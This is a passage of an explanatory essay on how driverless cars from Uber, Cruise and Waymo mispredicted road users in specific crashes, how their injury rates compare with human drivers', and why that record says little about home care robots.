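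Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, that many trips without such a death would suggest a very low risk per trip, but they give little evidence about the risk in a situation that rarely came up. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

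### A bus and a towed pickup

In March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to the company's filing, quoted by InsideEVs, the car detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus slowed down. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward, so the car braked too late. The Robot Report says the car hit the bus at about 10 mph and Cruise recalled 300 cars. Cruise updated its software two days after the collision and reported no other collisions from the same problem.

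The software mispredicted the bus's motion because it gave too much weight to an estimate of the hidden part of the bus while the visible part was slowing down. Predicting the motion correctly didn't require knowing why the driver was braking. A rule based on the measured distance and speed of the rear section would probably have made the car brake sooner.

In the Waymo case from December 2023, the software wrongly predicted the motion of a pickup that had no driver whose intentions it could infer. A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reports two minor collisions in quick succession. Nobody was hurt. Waymo (2024) attributed the wrong prediction to the mismatch between the two vehicles' orientations. Pickups normally travel in the direction they face, and the fault was in the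 behaviours the software expected of a pickup.

Cars with the same software can easily repeat each other's errors, while two human drivers might not have made the same mistake. A fleet's trips are therefore less independent than trips by the same number of human drivers. Shared software also lets a correction reach every car, and Waymo began installing one nine days after the collisions.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

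On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between that car and the one in front. She reported minor injuries. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times (*Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026) that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. By the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

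The available account doesn't point to a failure of intent inference, because the car had no behaviour to interpret until the child came into view. But the car could have allowed for children it couldn't see. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is investigating whether the car was cautious enough. A crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

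The car might have stopped in time if it had been going slightly slower. With steady braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. This calculation uses Waymo's approximate figures and assumes that braking started at the same point, but it shows why speed near the school matters more here than inferring the child's intent.

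In the Texas incident that Land Line reported, a school bus in Austin had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. A Waymo car stopped for it and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant made the immediate error by answering "No", and the car acted on that answer and drove past, even though it had already stopped for the signals. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

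Drivers have to stop for such a bus whether or not they expect a child to cross, so the rule offers protection without any need for prediction, provided the software follows it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. According to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing a correction in November 2025. NHTSA has yet to establish why, so it is too early to blame any one of perception, prediction or response for all of them.

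The death of a cat in San Francisco in late 2025 comes closer to a failure to understand a person. The Los Angeles Times reports that the cat, KitKat, spent several seconds under a Waymo car while a woman crouched beside it, trying to coax him out. The car then pulled away and crushed him. Critics argued that a human driver would have noticed that something was wrong. A driver who understood what the woman was doing could have inferred that an animal was under the car without seeing it. But a car programmed to stay still while anyone crouched beside it would also have spared the cat, without having to infer what she was doing.

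Several other serious injuries were not failures of intent inference by the driverless car:

- In Miami Beach in July 2026, another car hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, according to the company's report in The Machine Record.
- In Los Angeles the same month, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and then struck a Waymo, as The Machine Record also reports.
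- In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes this as the one death in the company's crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026.

In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her along the road. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that the dragging probably made her injuries worse. Any further harm from the dragging resulted from what the car did after the impact, regardless of what it had predicted beforehand.

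### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Individual accidents can show how a system fails, but not how often. Waymo compares its crashes in 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an expected 3.77 for human drivers.

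| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
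| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying a standard formula for random counts to Waymo's crashes and treating the human figures as exact. They therefore account for chance but not for any unfairness in the comparison.

Companies must report minor bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police, which could make comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers unfair. Waymo deals with this by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, and by raising the human injury figures to allow for unreported crashes. In a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported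 it. Their study covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and left out motorways.

By this method, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. The study had too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to show a difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate (0.38 to 3.69), but this came from three crashes. Waymo's later figures are much stronger evidence on this point because they cover over five times the distance, although the company analysed them itself.

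Neither comparison shows how the risk of death differs. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have had about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo acknowledges that it still hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

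Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 were empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they opened fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, and the large reduction in pedestrian injuries also supports it.

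Critics cited by Infobae argue that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to an insurance study in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. This suggests that the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

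If the critics are right about braking, robot designers can still learn that much of the benefit comes from seeing people and stopping quickly, which doesn't require the car to know what they want. The types of crash fit this explanation. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure included no difference. Fast braking and a long following distance help the robot avoid the car in front, but the driver behind has to predict what the robot will do.

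The figures support the conclusion that a whole system can be safer than human drivers, at least for injuries on the roads where it operates, even though its predictions sometimes fail. They don't separate the effects of prediction, sensors, braking and caution.

### Why the record does not carry over to homes

Touching somebody with a car is almost always a failure, and a car can do its job without it, but a care robot that helps a man out of bed has to hold him. If the robot becomes unsure halfway through the lift, letting go could drop him and freezing could leave him hanging painfully from its arms. The designer has to find a safe way to finish or reverse the lift, and the safe choice may depend on whether the man is trying to stand up or sit back down.

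Lanes, signals and rules about who goes first also restrict what people do on roads, which makes much of their behaviour predictable, and other drivers can usually tell what a car is for. In a kitchen, a woman who picks up a knife may be about to chop an onion, put the knife away or hand it to the robot. A robot that tidies the room must also decide whether a piece of paper on the table is rubbish or a note she wants to keep, and emergency braking doesn't help with that decision.

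Crash statistics would not include many of the mistakes such a robot could make, such as handing over the wrong tablets or throwing away the note. A company testing home robots would need to count wrong medicines, falls during lifts, unwanted contact and damaged or discarded belongings, and record how many times the robot attempted each task. To claim that the robot is safer than a person, it would also need those figures for relatives and paid carers. Teoh and colleagues could use police records of about 900,000 human crash involvements for their comparison, but the police don't record medication mistakes made at home.
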